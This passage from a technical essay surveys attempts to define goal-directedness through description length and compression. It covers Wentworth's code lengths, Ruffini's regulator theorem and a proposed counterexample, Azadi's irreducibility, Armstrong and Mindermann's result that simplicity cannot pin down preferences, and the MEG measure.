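| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.47 | 0.47 | less than 0.01 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |

The last two columns add up to the expected code length. The entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the outcome's actual distribution from the model. Wentworth therefore splits every goal into making the world more predictable and making it look like the model. The builder who never fails matches the model less well than the one who succeeds nine times out of ten, but has a shorter expected code length because the outcome is more predictable.

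One commenter asked how this could describe an agent that always wants more paperclips, since its utility has no upper limit but a codeword can't be shorter than zero bits. Wentworth replied that we can cap the number of paperclips at n and then let n grow. Every codeword gets longer without limit, but the difference in length between any two converges, and each extra paperclip still shortens the codeword by one bit.

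These are Shannon code lengths, not Kolmogorov complexities. They depend on a model we choose to fit the goal, and the model may be very hard to describe. Another commenter imagines a world with 2^100 possible states, of which he hates 2^98, chosen at random, and likes the rest. Singling out one of the states he likes takes 99.58 bits, compared with 100 bits for any state, so fully satisfying his preferences hardly narrows down the state of the world. He objects that this makes the equation in the title true only in a degenerate sense.

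The equation holds for his example, but the number of bits saved means little. If the utilities are 0 and 1, replacing a hated state with a liked one saves one bit. If they are 0 and 1,000, it saves 1,000 bits, although his preferences are the same. A description of his model must also specify which states he hates, and that takes about 10^30 bits.

Since every utility function has a corresponding model, the equivalence can't be used to identify which systems have goals. A constant utility function corresponds to a model in which all outcomes are equally likely, and every system minimises the expected code length under that model. A falling stone also does so under a model chosen to give nearly all the probability to the path it takes. Wentworth doesn't require a separate optimiser, because a system counts if it changes over time in a way that keeps shortening the code. A ball rolling into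 a valley does this under a model that makes low positions more likely.

Wentworth hoped to build on this and, according to the commenter Thomas Kwa, aimed to prove that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a model of the world and a search process. Wentworth hadn't proved this when Kwa offered $5,000 for a proof.

### Regulators that make the world simpler

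A finished house has a short codeword in Wentworth's code because the builder wants a house, even though an empty plot has lower Kolmogorov complexity. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) applies Kolmogorov complexity directly to the outcome, which removes the need to choose a code that fits the goal.

His starting point is a claim that the cyberneticists Conant and Ashby made in 1970, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Critics have found their definitions loose and doubted that the proof supports the claim. Ruffini offers a version in terms of programs. The world W and the regulator R are deterministic programs that exchange signals for N steps, and W produces a string x of N bits, the readout. For comparison, we replace R with a null regulator that sends only zeros, and W produces another readout, y. R is a good regulator if

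$$\Delta=K(y)-K(x)>0.$$

For a thermostat, x might be the record of a room's temperature, which goes up and down within a narrow band. If the heater is off, the record is y, which follows the weather and takes more bits to describe than x.

A regulator contains a model of the world, in Ruffini's sense, if the two programs share information. He measures this by the number of bits we save by describing them together,

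$$M(W:R)=K(W)+K(R)-K(W,R).$$

His theorem concerns an observer who sees x and starts from the Solomonoff prior over programs. For some constant C, the probability of any particular pair satisfies

$$P(W,R\mid x)\le C\,2^{M(W:R)-\Delta}.$$

The proof starts with the prior weight of a pair, which is about 2^−K(W,R), and the total weight of all programs that print x, which is about 2^−K(x). Dividing the first by the second gives the probability, given x, of a pair that prints x, which is about 2^(K(x)−K(W,R)). By the definition of M, the exponent equals K(x) − K(W) − K(R) + M(W:R). W produces y when the regulator sends only zeros, so a program for W also gives us y, and K(W) is at least K(y) minus a constant. The exponent is then at most M(W:R) − Δ − K(R) plus a constant, and we can drop K(R) because it's never negative.

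Ruffini concludes that a large Δ makes it very unlikely that the regulator shares little information with the world, but the K(R) term he drops undermines this conclusion. Two programs can't share more information than the shorter one contains, so M(W:R) exceeds K(R) by at most a constant. If we keep K(R), it cancels any increase in a pair's probability from shared information, so every pair has a probability of at most about 2^−Δ, however much information they share.

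Suppose the thermostat takes 200 bits to describe, the unregulated temperature record 50,000 and the regulated one 5,000. Every pair of world and thermostat that could explain the regulated record then has a probability below about 2^−45,000. The probability is this low because a full description of the world has to include the weather, and a vast number of weather histories are compatible with the same steady room temperature. It doesn't depend on any information the thermostat contains about the world. The combined probability of these histories may be quite high, even though each one is very improbable.

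Ruffini then makes a claim about totals, stating that the probability of M(W:R) falling k or more bits short of Δ is at most a constant times 2^−k. By this bound, our thermostat would be practically impossible, because it can share only about 200 bits with the world and so would fall about 44,800 bits short. The journal version, *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2026), repeats the claim.

A world with a switch provides a counterexample. If the regulator's first signal is 1, the readout is all zeros, and otherwise it is a patternless string y. The regulator always sends 1, so it takes only a few bits to describe and shares only a few bits with the world, yet Δ is nearly as large as K(y). Describing this world takes only a constant number of bits more than describing y. By the coding theorem, the pairs whose unregulated readout is y have a total weight of at most a constant times 2^−K(y), so the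 pair with the switch has at least a fixed fraction of that weight. This holds for every y, so regulators that share almost no information with the world keep at least a fixed fraction of the probability however large Δ becomes.

The mistake seems to be in a lemma about long programs. Ruffini needs the probability of a program to fall exponentially with its length, but he shows only that the probability at each length is below a constant.

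Part of the argument still holds. If we already know K(W) and K(R), each bit that the two programs share doubles the probability of the pair. In some worlds, a regulator also needs a lot of information. Ruffini considers one where the regulator flips some bits of a fixed disturbance to produce the readout. A regulator that sends random bits has a chance of at most 2^(1−Δ) of simplifying a patternless disturbance by Δ bits, so a regulator that cancels the disturbance has almost certainly stored a copy of it. A thermostat doesn't need to store the weather because it can measure the temperature and react.

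The thermostat may still contain a very small model. Ruffini suggests that its rule reflects the facts that heating raises the temperature and that a room warms up slowly. This is reasonable, but we learn it by looking at how the rule works. Under the internal model principle, a stricter standard from control engineering, a controller can perfectly regulate certain systems only if it contains a working copy of whatever generates the signals it must track or cancel. A simple on/off thermostat doesn't meet this condition, and the room's temperature keeps oscillating.

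### Does a regulator have a goal?

By the coding theorem, the regulated readout is about 2^Δ times as probable under the Solomonoff prior as the unregulated one. Ruffini infers from this that the regulator acts as if its goal were to minimise K(x). He adds that the regulator need not calculate K or contain a separate planner.

Keeping the temperature record simple is the wrong goal to attribute to a thermostat, though, even as a description of its behaviour. A room at a steady 15 degrees has about as simple a temperature record as one at a steady 20, but the owner set the thermostat to 20. A faulty thermostat that blows a fuse and leaves the thermometer reading zero scores better on Ruffini's measure than a working one.

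Using the error (the temperature minus the setting) as the readout helps only partly. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, halving their standard deviation saves one bit per reading. But their average doesn't affect the code length, so a thermostat that always keeps the room exactly five degrees too warm scores as well as one that always matches the setting. The observer also supplies part of the goal by choosing which temperature to subtract.

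Many goals require making things more complex. Someone who writes a novel on blank pages makes the pages much harder to describe, so Δ is negative. A high Δ is therefore neither necessary for having a goal nor enough to identify the goal.

It is also hard to show that Δ is high. Ruffini proposes estimating it with an ordinary file compressor. But if the weather came from a short simulation with a simple starting state, K(y) would be small even if the compressor's estimate were large, and no thermostat could have a large Δ. Chaitin's limit applies to any attempt to prove that K(y) is large.

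*The Algorithmic Regulator* doesn't determine whose goal the regulation serves, either. *Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* (2026) builds on the theorem but counts a persistent pattern as an agent only if its regulator is inside it. On this definition, the air in a heated room isn't an agent, though the house with its thermostat might be. We can't determine where the regulator is from the complexity of the readout.

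### Agents as systems that resist compression

Some people have the opposite intuition, that a short formula can't describe an agent. If a simple rule predicts everything a system will do, the system may seem more like a mechanism than something with a will of its own.

Azadi (2025) argues in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* that genuine autonomy implies unpredictability. He defines a system as autonomous if its internal state doesn't depend only on its current input, it generates actions from that state, and it can both sense and change its environment. He argues that such a system can simulate any computer, so some questions about its future are undecidable. For example, no general method can determine whether it will ever reach a given state, because such a method would also determine which programs halt.

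Azadi's proof shows that some autonomous systems are universal, but not that all are, because he chooses the agent's rule to match that of a universal computer. A thermostat that stores whether its heater is on, and switches it at a different temperature in each case, seems to meet all three conditions, but it can't run arbitrary programs. Undecidability isn't sufficient for having a goal either, since the Game of Life can contain a universal computer. Azadi himself denies that AI systems can have genuine agency, however complex they are.

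His other criterion uses Kolmogorov complexity. Let X_t be the system's trajectory, the list of its states up to step t, and s_0 its initial state. He claims that for a deterministic system whose future we can't predict faster than by simulating it,

$$K(X_t\mid s_0)\ge \alpha t$$

for some positive constant α once t is large enough. Each step would then add new information.

But no system with a fixed deterministic rule satisfies this. A program can contain the rule, read s_0 and run for t steps, so

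$$K(X_t\mid s_0)\le K(t)+O(1).$$

If the rule takes 5,000 bits to describe, a million steps take only about 5,030, because the description only has to add the number of steps. Azadi's definition of irreducibility has the same problem. It requires the complexity of a process's output, given its input, to be about as large as its running time, but that complexity can't be much larger than the program for the process, however long the process runs.

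Azadi seems to have in mind the time it takes to work out what a system will do. He acknowledges that his framework needs to distinguish kinds of irreducibility and mentions logical depth, which is roughly how long an object's shortest programs take to produce it.

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* adopts Azadi's criterion of linear growth and adds two drives. Curiosity makes an agent look for situations that it predicts badly. Empowerment makes it look for situations in which its actions have many different and reliable effects. The paper measures empowerment over n actions by

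$$\max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;S_{t+n}),$$

the largest amount of information that the actions A^n can carry about the state S that follows them.

### A random walker

A system that chooses among four directions by flipping two coins at every step has no goal, but it meets the criterion of linear growth. Its path takes about two bits per step to describe, or about 20,000 bits after 10,000 steps. The system that heads for a target cell in the maze fails the criterion, because its path takes little more than 1,014 bits to describe.

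We could also replace the coins with a short program that generates random-looking numbers. The path would then have a short description and fail the criterion, although an observer who didn't know the program might see no difference. Whether the system has a goal surely doesn't depend on whether its numbers come from coins or from a program.

Curiosity doesn't clearly exclude the random walker. If the walker has to predict its next position before the coins land, its prediction error stays at two bits per step. The paper describes curiosity both as minimising prediction error and as being rewarded for prediction error. Under the second description, a system could collect rewards indefinitely by watching its own coin flips.

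Empowerment doesn't directly exclude the random walker either. On an open grid, ten moves can lead to 121 different cells, so the empowerment is log₂ 121, or about 6.9 bits. Empowerment is a maximum over all ways of choosing actions, so it is the same for any system in that cell with the same four moves. Unlike an agent, the random walker doesn't head for places with more empowerment. It is a poor example of an agent because it doesn't pursue anything, not because its path is too easy to compress.

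### What the description takes for granted

Much of the disagreement with the view that goals give short descriptions arises because the two sides are describing different things. Suppose a target moves at random around an open grid, and a follower always steps onto the cell the target has just left. Suppose also that the follower's rule takes 50 bits to describe. The table shows roughly how many bits it takes to describe 10,000 steps, ignoring the few needed to state the number of steps.

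| System | Path, given only where everything starts | Path, given also what the system observes |
|---|---|---|
| Random walker | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Follower | 20,050 | 50 |
| "Always go up" | 20 | 20 |

The follower's path is as patternless as the target's, but its policy is short. An agent with a simple goal can therefore produce an incompressible trajectory, because it is responding to an unpredictable world. The follower's behaviour is easy to describe given its observations, but the random walker's is not.

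*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* comes close to conceding this. It raises an apparent paradox, that an ideal optimiser would be predictable and so wouldn't be an agent. Its solution is that predicting the agent requires the agent's entire past experience as well as the optimiser's formula. But if the formula and the experience together predict the agent, its behaviour has a short description once the experience is given, which is compatible with the agent having a simple goal.

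The two views still conflict over running time. If simulating an agent were the fastest way to predict it, Dennett's observer would save no work by treating the pattern in the Game of Life as a chess player. Both views can be right only if they concern different predictions. Predicting the exact state of every cell may require simulation, while an observer who assumes the pattern is trying to win can still predict its next move quickly, though fallibly.

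## The sceptical view: simplicity does not reveal which goal a system has

An observer who predicts a chess player's next move by assuming that the player wants to win also assumes that the player is good at getting what it wants. The same moves fit a player that wants to lose and always picks the move that serves this aim worst. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour can't settle which description is right, and that preferring the simpler one doesn't either.

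The sceptical argument is directed at inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from behaviour. Most of its methods assume that the observed person acts optimally, apart from random noise. But many human errors are systematic. People forget things, plan too few steps ahead and hold false beliefs. An observer who doesn't know how someone errs has to infer both what the person wants and how the person turns wants into actions.

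### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person's wants by a reward function R, which gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state of the world. A planner p turns a reward function into a deterministic policy π. It may do this arbitrarily badly, since it has to contain all the person's biases. The pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer would add no information.

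One example is a smoker who is always either calm or stressed. He smokes when stressed and abstains when calm. His stress comes and goes regardless of whether he smokes, so he has no reason to plan ahead.

The first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The smoker's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

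The smoker's behaviour doesn't make any reward function less likely either, unless we know something about planners. Suppose each of the four rewards (two actions in two states) is −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3^4 = 81 reward functions. There are four policies, and a planner assigns one of them to each reward function, so there are 4^81 planners. For any given reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners return the smoker's policy. If we consider all planners equally likely, his behaviour has a probability of 1/4 under every reward function, so seeing it doesn't change our beliefs about what he wants.

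This ignorance matters to anyone who wants to help him. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved for corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy a helper follows, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function. Suppose the helper decides each time whether the smoker gets a cigarette. If the right choice is worth 1 point and the wrong one −1, a wrong choice loses 2 points compared with the right one. Tossing a coin loses 1 point on average, and no other rule guarantees a smaller loss. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, found little new in this part and thought the result about simplicity was the main contribution.

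### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann show that some of the simplest pairs of planner and reward function are useless, and they build three such pairs from the policy itself. Favouring simple hypotheses therefore does not remove this impossibility result, although it usually removes others of this kind.

The first combines the zero reward function with the indifferent planner, p_π, which returns π whatever reward function it receives. The second combines the behaviour-copying reward, R_π, with the greedy planner, p_g, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The third negates both parts of the second. For any planner p, the negative planner −p treats each reward function as p would treat its negative:

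$$(-p)(R)=p(-R),\qquad\text{so}\qquad(-p)(-R)=p(R).$$

The anti-greedy planner −p_g therefore picks the action with the lowest reward, and it returns π when it receives −R_π.

The table applies these constructions to the smoker and adds two readings that a person might actually consider. In each middle column, the first number is the reward for abstaining and the second is the reward for smoking.

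| Reading | When calm | When stressed | What the planner picks | When he errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wants nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | what he in fact does | never |
| He wants to do exactly what he does | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | the highest reward | never |
| He wants to do anything else | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | the lowest reward | always |
| He wants to abstain | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | the highest when calm, the lowest when stressed | when stressed |
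| He wants to smoke | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | the lowest when calm, the highest when stressed | when calm |

All five readings predict the same behaviour. The last two are opposites. In one, he is trying to quit smoking and gives in under stress. In the other, he wants to smoke all the time but only manages it when stress loosens his self-control.

### Why the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any

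The proof uses six basic operations, each of which should take only a few lines of code in an ordinary programming language:

$$f_1(p)=(p,0),\qquad f_2(R)=(p_g,R),\qquad f_3(p,R)=p(R),$$

$$f_4(p,R)=(-p,-R),\qquad f_5(\pi)=p_\pi,\qquad f_6(\pi)=R_\pi.$$

We start with the pair in which the smoker wants to abstain. Applying its planner to its reward function (f₃) gives his policy. Turning that policy into an indifferent planner (f₅) and attaching the zero reward function (f₁) gives the first degenerate pair. Turning the policy into a copying reward (f₆) and attaching the greedy planner (f₂) gives the second. Negating both parts of the second pair (f₄) gives the third. The same steps work for any pair and any policy.

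Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if none of these three sequences, and no use of f₄ alone, adds more than c bits to the complexity of any pair. Now let (p, R) be the simplest pair compatible with π. The sequences turn it into the degenerate pairs, so

$$K(p_\pi,0)\le K(p,R)+c,$$

and the same bound holds for the other two. The degenerate pairs are compatible with π as well, so they can't be simpler than the simplest pair. All three therefore lie within c bits of the minimum.

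The result about opposite goals is even shorter. Applying f₄ to a pair adds at most c bits, and applying it again restores the original pair, so

$$|K(p,R)-K(-p,-R)|\le c.$$

Simplicity is therefore weak evidence about whether the smoker wants to abstain or to smoke. Even if one pair is three bits shorter than the other, the Solomonoff prior makes it only eight times as probable, and nothing in the argument implies that the shorter pair is the true one.

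Both results depend on the reference machine, because a contrived language could make the true pair far shorter than all the others. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages only informally, by requiring a c that seems intuitively low enough. The NIPS reviewer complained that a similar constant in the submitted version might be large. But the operations are short to write in familiar languages (picking the highest of several rewards takes one loop), so a c of a few hundred bits seems plausible.

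### What the proof leaves open

A difference of a few hundred bits has a large effect on a prior, even though it may be small compared with the length of a description of a person. If c is 100, a degenerate pair could be 100 bits longer than the simplest pair, and would then be 2^100 times less probable under the Solomonoff prior. To show that simplicity leads us to a degenerate pair, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the pair that people would endorse to be clearly more complex than the minimum. They conjecture that it is, but say their arguments are mostly qualitative.

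*Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a later post on the same result, gives the reasoning in brief: biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does. The chain rule shows how much more. A pair determines its policy, so

$$K(p,R)=K(\pi)+K\bigl((p,R)\mid\pi^{*}\bigr)+O(1),$$

where π* is the shortest program for the policy. The last complexity is the number of bits needed to find the pair once we have that program. For the degenerate pairs it's tiny. The conjecture amounts to the claim that for the endorsed pair it is large.

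Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons to believe this. The first is that an endorsed pair has to specify how badly people err in every situation. In experiments on anchoring, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The last column of the table gives a simpler example. Under the endorsed reading, the smoker errs when stressed but not when calm, whereas under a degenerate pair he either always errs or never does.

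The second reason is that judgements about rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, people disagree about which choices are rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. So which pair we endorse may depend on facts about us that can't be found in the person's behaviour. The third reason is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour and haven't found one.

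Critics reply that none of this compares the endorsed pair with the shortest program for the policy. Suppose that program stores a reward function and applies a planner to it. Then π* already contains both parts, and a short instruction can extract them along with all the facts about biases. The endorsed pair would be about as simple as the policy, and each degenerate pair would contain the endorsed pair. Armstrong accepts that this is possible, but takes the failure to find a simple extraction method as evidence against it. That evidence seems weak, because nobody has anything close to the shortest program for a person's behaviour from which to extract a pair.

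Whether the conjecture holds probably depends on the system. In the maze, the shortest description we have of the target-seeking policy consists of a 14-bit target and a 1,000-bit planner. If there is no shorter one, extracting the pair takes almost no extra bits and the conjecture is false for this system. The result about opposite goals still holds, since a planner that minimises rewards produces the same policy when given the negative of the target's reward function, and this pair is just as simple. The conjecture is more plausible for people. A brain probably doesn't contain one stored reward function and a separate planner for maximising it, and a good theory of the brain may have many parts, none of which is clearly the reward.

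Critics also argue that the same reasoning would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. The true laws and initial conditions of the universe produce a certain history. An empty beginning with a law that lists every event would produce the same history, and so would a beginning that contains the whole history with a law that does nothing.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* suggests that preferences might differ from physics in this respect. No observation could favour general relativity over a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires, but it doesn't matter which theory we use for prediction. Two accounts of someone's preferences can also make identical predictions, but an AI that maximised one would act very differently from an AI that maximised the other. A commenter on the post gives the example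 of an AI that learns that a man drinks coffee only because of some weakness and doesn't really want it. By the same kind of inference, the AI might decide that he is mistaken not to take heroin, since he would act as if he wanted it once he had tried it.

Critics reply that physicists want more than predictions: they also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, which they can't learn from a law that merely lists events. This is true, but a policy already specifies what the man would do under other conditions. Two pairs can imply the same policy and still differ on whether he should have the coffee.

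### Time limits and other repairs

One might hope to exclude the degenerate pairs because they waste time. To apply the greedy planner to the copying reward, we have to run the policy once for each available action just to see which one scores a point. With 30 legal moves in chess, we would run the policy 30 times to choose one move. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that include running time:

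$$Kt(p,R)=\min\bigl[\,|\alpha_p|+|\alpha_R|+\log t\,\bigr],\qquad KT(p,R)=\min\bigl[\,|\alpha_p|+|\alpha_R|+t\,\bigr].$$

Here α_p and α_R are programs for the planner and the reward function, and t is the time it takes to run α_p on α_R.

Neither Kt nor KT significantly penalises the indifferent planner. It ignores the reward function and runs the policy once, so its planner-reward pair takes barely more time than the policy alone. For the copying reward, running the policy 30 times adds only log₂ 30, or about 5 bits, to Kt. It adds a lot to KT, but Armstrong and Mindermann have a way to avoid that increase.

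They put each half of the pair in a wrapper. The reward wrapper, W, contains a program α for the policy. Given a state and an action, it runs α on the state and returns 1 if the result matches the action and 0 otherwise. The planner wrapper, W′, first reads the source code of the reward function. If the code has the form W(α), it extracts α, runs it once and returns the result. Otherwise, it does what the greedy planner would do. W′ always gives the same output as the greedy planner, but on a copying reward it takes only slightly longer to run than the policy.

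The proof is only a sketch, and its trick requires a planner that can read source code. A planner that could only look up the value of each action would still have to check them all. But the indifferent pair doesn't need the trick, so these measures can't remove all the degenerate pairs. The main argument also still has a gap, because the endorsed pair could be the one with the lowest complexity once we include time. Including time may even make this more likely, since a brain has to work quickly.

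Limiting the complexity of only one half of the pair doesn't help either. The indifferent pair passes a limit on the reward function because its reward is zero, and the copying pair passes a limit on the planner because the greedy planner is so short. Some people have suggested requiring the two halves to be about equally complex, which excludes all three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that we can divide the states into two groups and treat each differently. For the smoker, the reward could be zero when he is calm, with a planner that always abstains, and smoking could be worth 1 when he is stressed, with a planner that picks the highest reward. This spreads the complexity over both halves, but the pair is still degenerate. They concede that it may not be the simplest pair that meets the requirement, but see no reason to think that a sensible pair would be simpler.

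### Whether a system has a goal, and which goal it has

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a person has a reward function and ask which one it is. Most of the definitions in earlier sections are meant to answer a different question, whether a system has a goal at all. Two observers could agree that a chess player's moves are too well organised to be aimless, but disagree about whether the player is trying to win or lose.

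Finding a planner and reward that together reproduce a system's behaviour doesn't show that the system has a goal, because every system has such a pair. A falling stone, for example, fits a planner that ignores its reward, paired with a reward of zero. Definitions based on description length therefore require the goal to explain the behaviour through an optimiser, or something close to one.

Fixing the planner in this way removes the ambiguity between a goal and its negative. If a policy π is optimal for both R and −R, then no other policy scores higher or lower on R than π does. All policies therefore have the same score, which happens only for a goal that is trivial in that environment, such as the constant goal. If the smoker is an optimiser, we can't say he wants to abstain, because he would then abstain when stressed too. Nor can we say he wants to smoke. Of the five readings in the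 table, only the copying reward with the greedy planner remains.

We can then exclude the copying reward, R_π, by requiring the goal to be much simpler than the policy. As we saw earlier, R_π can't be simpler than π by more than a small constant. In the maze, the policy takes 1,014 bits. If recovering it from the copying reward takes a 30-bit program, the copying reward takes at least 984 bits. A rule that the goal must be at least 500 bits simpler than the policy would accept the target and reject the copying reward. We still need to restrict the planner, because with an unrestricted planner the zero reward function would also pass this test.

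Neither requirement helps much with the smoker as described. His policy is one of only four, so it takes just two bits to write down, and no goal could be much simpler than the policy.

Fixing the planner must include fixing its beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a full house in a poker game against Bob. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and infer from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and infer from his confidence that she will probably lose. In this hand the two goals are exact negatives of each other, and Alice acts rationally either way.

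Looking inside the system might help here. If Alice runs on a program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it's above one half, she seems to want the money. If the program estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it's below one half, she seems to want Bob. But this works only if the variables in the program mean what their names suggest, and the variables in a brain have no names.

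### The cost for people

If we treat people as optimisers, we have to say that they want whatever they do. A smoker would then want to smoke whenever he is stressed, however much he regrets it. If we also require goals to be simple, a person who makes many systematic mistakes may have no goal, because any goal for which all the person's actions are exactly optimal could be nearly as complex as the actions. Vanessa Kosoy's measure g allows for imperfect pursuit of a goal, but her conjecture that agents have well-defined goals applies only to very intelligent agents, and people may not be intelligent enough.

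Most work on inverse reinforcement learning relaxes the assumption by using a planner that makes random mistakes. It picks each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's long-run value. Suppose we keep watching the smoker and find that he smokes 90 per cent of the time when stressed. Under this planner, he values smoking ln 9, or about 2.2, points more than abstaining when stressed. Further observations at the same rate would only make us more certain of this.

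*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the random planner can also rationalise any policy that gives every action some chance. One reward that does so is R(s, a) = ln π(a|s), a version of the behaviour-copying goal that allows for randomness. If the person doesn't choose the way this planner does, the inferred reward may not be their own.

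Even when the planner is right, behaviour doesn't determine the reward completely. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the theorem that a known planner of this kind identifies the reward only up to changes of the form

$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Phi(s')\mid s,a\bigr],$$

where Φ is any bounded function of the state, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. When we add up the discounted rewards, each Φ term cancels against one from the previous step, until only the value at the starting state is left. Every policy gains the same amount, so the choice between policies stays the same. Since the smoker can't affect his stress, we can add any amount to both of his rewards in the stressed state without changing his behaviour. We could know exactly how he chooses and still not know whether he minds being stressed.

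*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to continuous states and actions and adds that rewards can also differ in situations the optimal policy never reaches. These ambiguities are much milder than the one Armstrong and Mindermann found. If several rewards differ only by a Φ, an AI that maximised one would also maximise the others, provided the world works in the same way.

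In practice, people's planners are never known exactly. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) accept the result that the planner and the reward cannot be learned together from behaviour, and ask how wrong an assumed planner can be before the inferred reward is badly wrong. They cite experiments in which wrong assumptions about human choice led to large errors, which shrank as the assumptions improved. They also cite an attempt to learn the planner from data in a separate step, which ran into serious practical difficulties.

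Rough assumptions can be good enough in a narrow setting. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model with 360 million parameters that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million trips on Google Maps and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. They point out that economists have also long inferred preferences by assuming rational choice, and face the same problem that several rewards can fit one behaviour. But the assumption is more reasonable for familiar routes, because someone who drives home every day has had plenty of practice at choosing a route and probably has no conflicting desires about getting there.

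The assumption of near-optimal behaviour is still standard. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) assumes players are at least approximately optimal, and even then mostly aims to find a reward that leads to the same strategic behaviour, not the players' exact reward. Results like these don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because they assume knowledge of the planner that behaviour alone can't provide.

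Armstrong and Mindermann call such knowledge a normative assumption, and compare their result to Hume's view that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. For the smoker, we could assume that people choose well when calm and badly when stressed. His behaviour then implies that he wants to abstain, but only because we decided in advance to count his calm choices and not his stressed ones. Many people would decide the same way, and Armstrong and Mindermann take such agreement as a sign that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that an AI with a good grasp of human concepts might not need each assumption spelled out, and that telling it to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true could be enough.

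## Measures that leave complexity out

No program computes K, so scoring a real system by description length requires a substitute, usually the size of a compressed file. Olifer (2017), in *Generating behavioral acts of predetermined apparent complexity*, proposes recording what an agent senses and does, compressing the record with gzip, and using the compressed length to estimate its complexity. Such estimates tend to be too high, especially for simple behaviour. Gzip compressed a file of 1,024 zero bytes to 35 bytes, or 280 bits. If a record of "always go up" compressed equally well, its estimated complexity would be about 280 bits instead of 20, an excess far larger than the 14 bits that name a target in the maze.

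Gzip also misses some patterns completely. According to *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016), popular compressors exploit only statistical regularities, such as stretches of data that repeat within a limited window. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) gives gzip's window as 32 kilobytes. A short program can print any number of binary digits of pi, but they contain no useful repeats. *Estimating the Algorithmic Complexity of Stock Markets* (2015) reports that gzip made a series built from these digits about half a per cent larger.

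When an agent plans a route to a target in a winding maze, its moves follow from the layout but needn't repeat. A compressor that can't search the maze may not be able to shorten them much, so the behaviour that a goal explains best could look almost random. Several researchers have instead proposed measures that don't use description length.

### Prediction compared with chance

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) keep Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps predict it. They measure how much better the goal predicts the system's actions than random guessing does, and call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

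The calculation starts from a causal model, which consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. In the paper's running example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, and cheese is equally likely to be to its left or right. The variables are the cheese's position S, the mouse's move D, and whether the mouse gets the cheese, T. The observer picks D as a possible decision and adds a hypothetical utility of +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

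We then need to know what a mouse with this goal would do. MacDermott and colleagues don't assume that it would be good at getting cheese. For each expected utility that some policy could achieve, they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other way. This assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and how well it does. For a single decision, these maximum entropy policies have the form

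$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]\bigr)}{\sum_{d'}\exp\bigl(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s]\bigr)}.$$

The number β measures rationality. At zero, the policy is completely random, at high values it nearly always picks the best action, and at negative values it favours the worst. For a series of decisions, the same formula replaces the expected utility with a value that takes later steps into account.

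The score uses whichever β predicts the system best:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_D\Bigl(\log\pi_\beta(D\mid\cdot)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\Bigr)\Bigr],$$

where |D| is the number of options at each decision and the logarithms are natural, so the score is in nats.

Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the policy that matches this has β = ln 2. The average log probability of its moves under that policy is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. The score measures evidence, so it can be higher when there are more decisions to observe.

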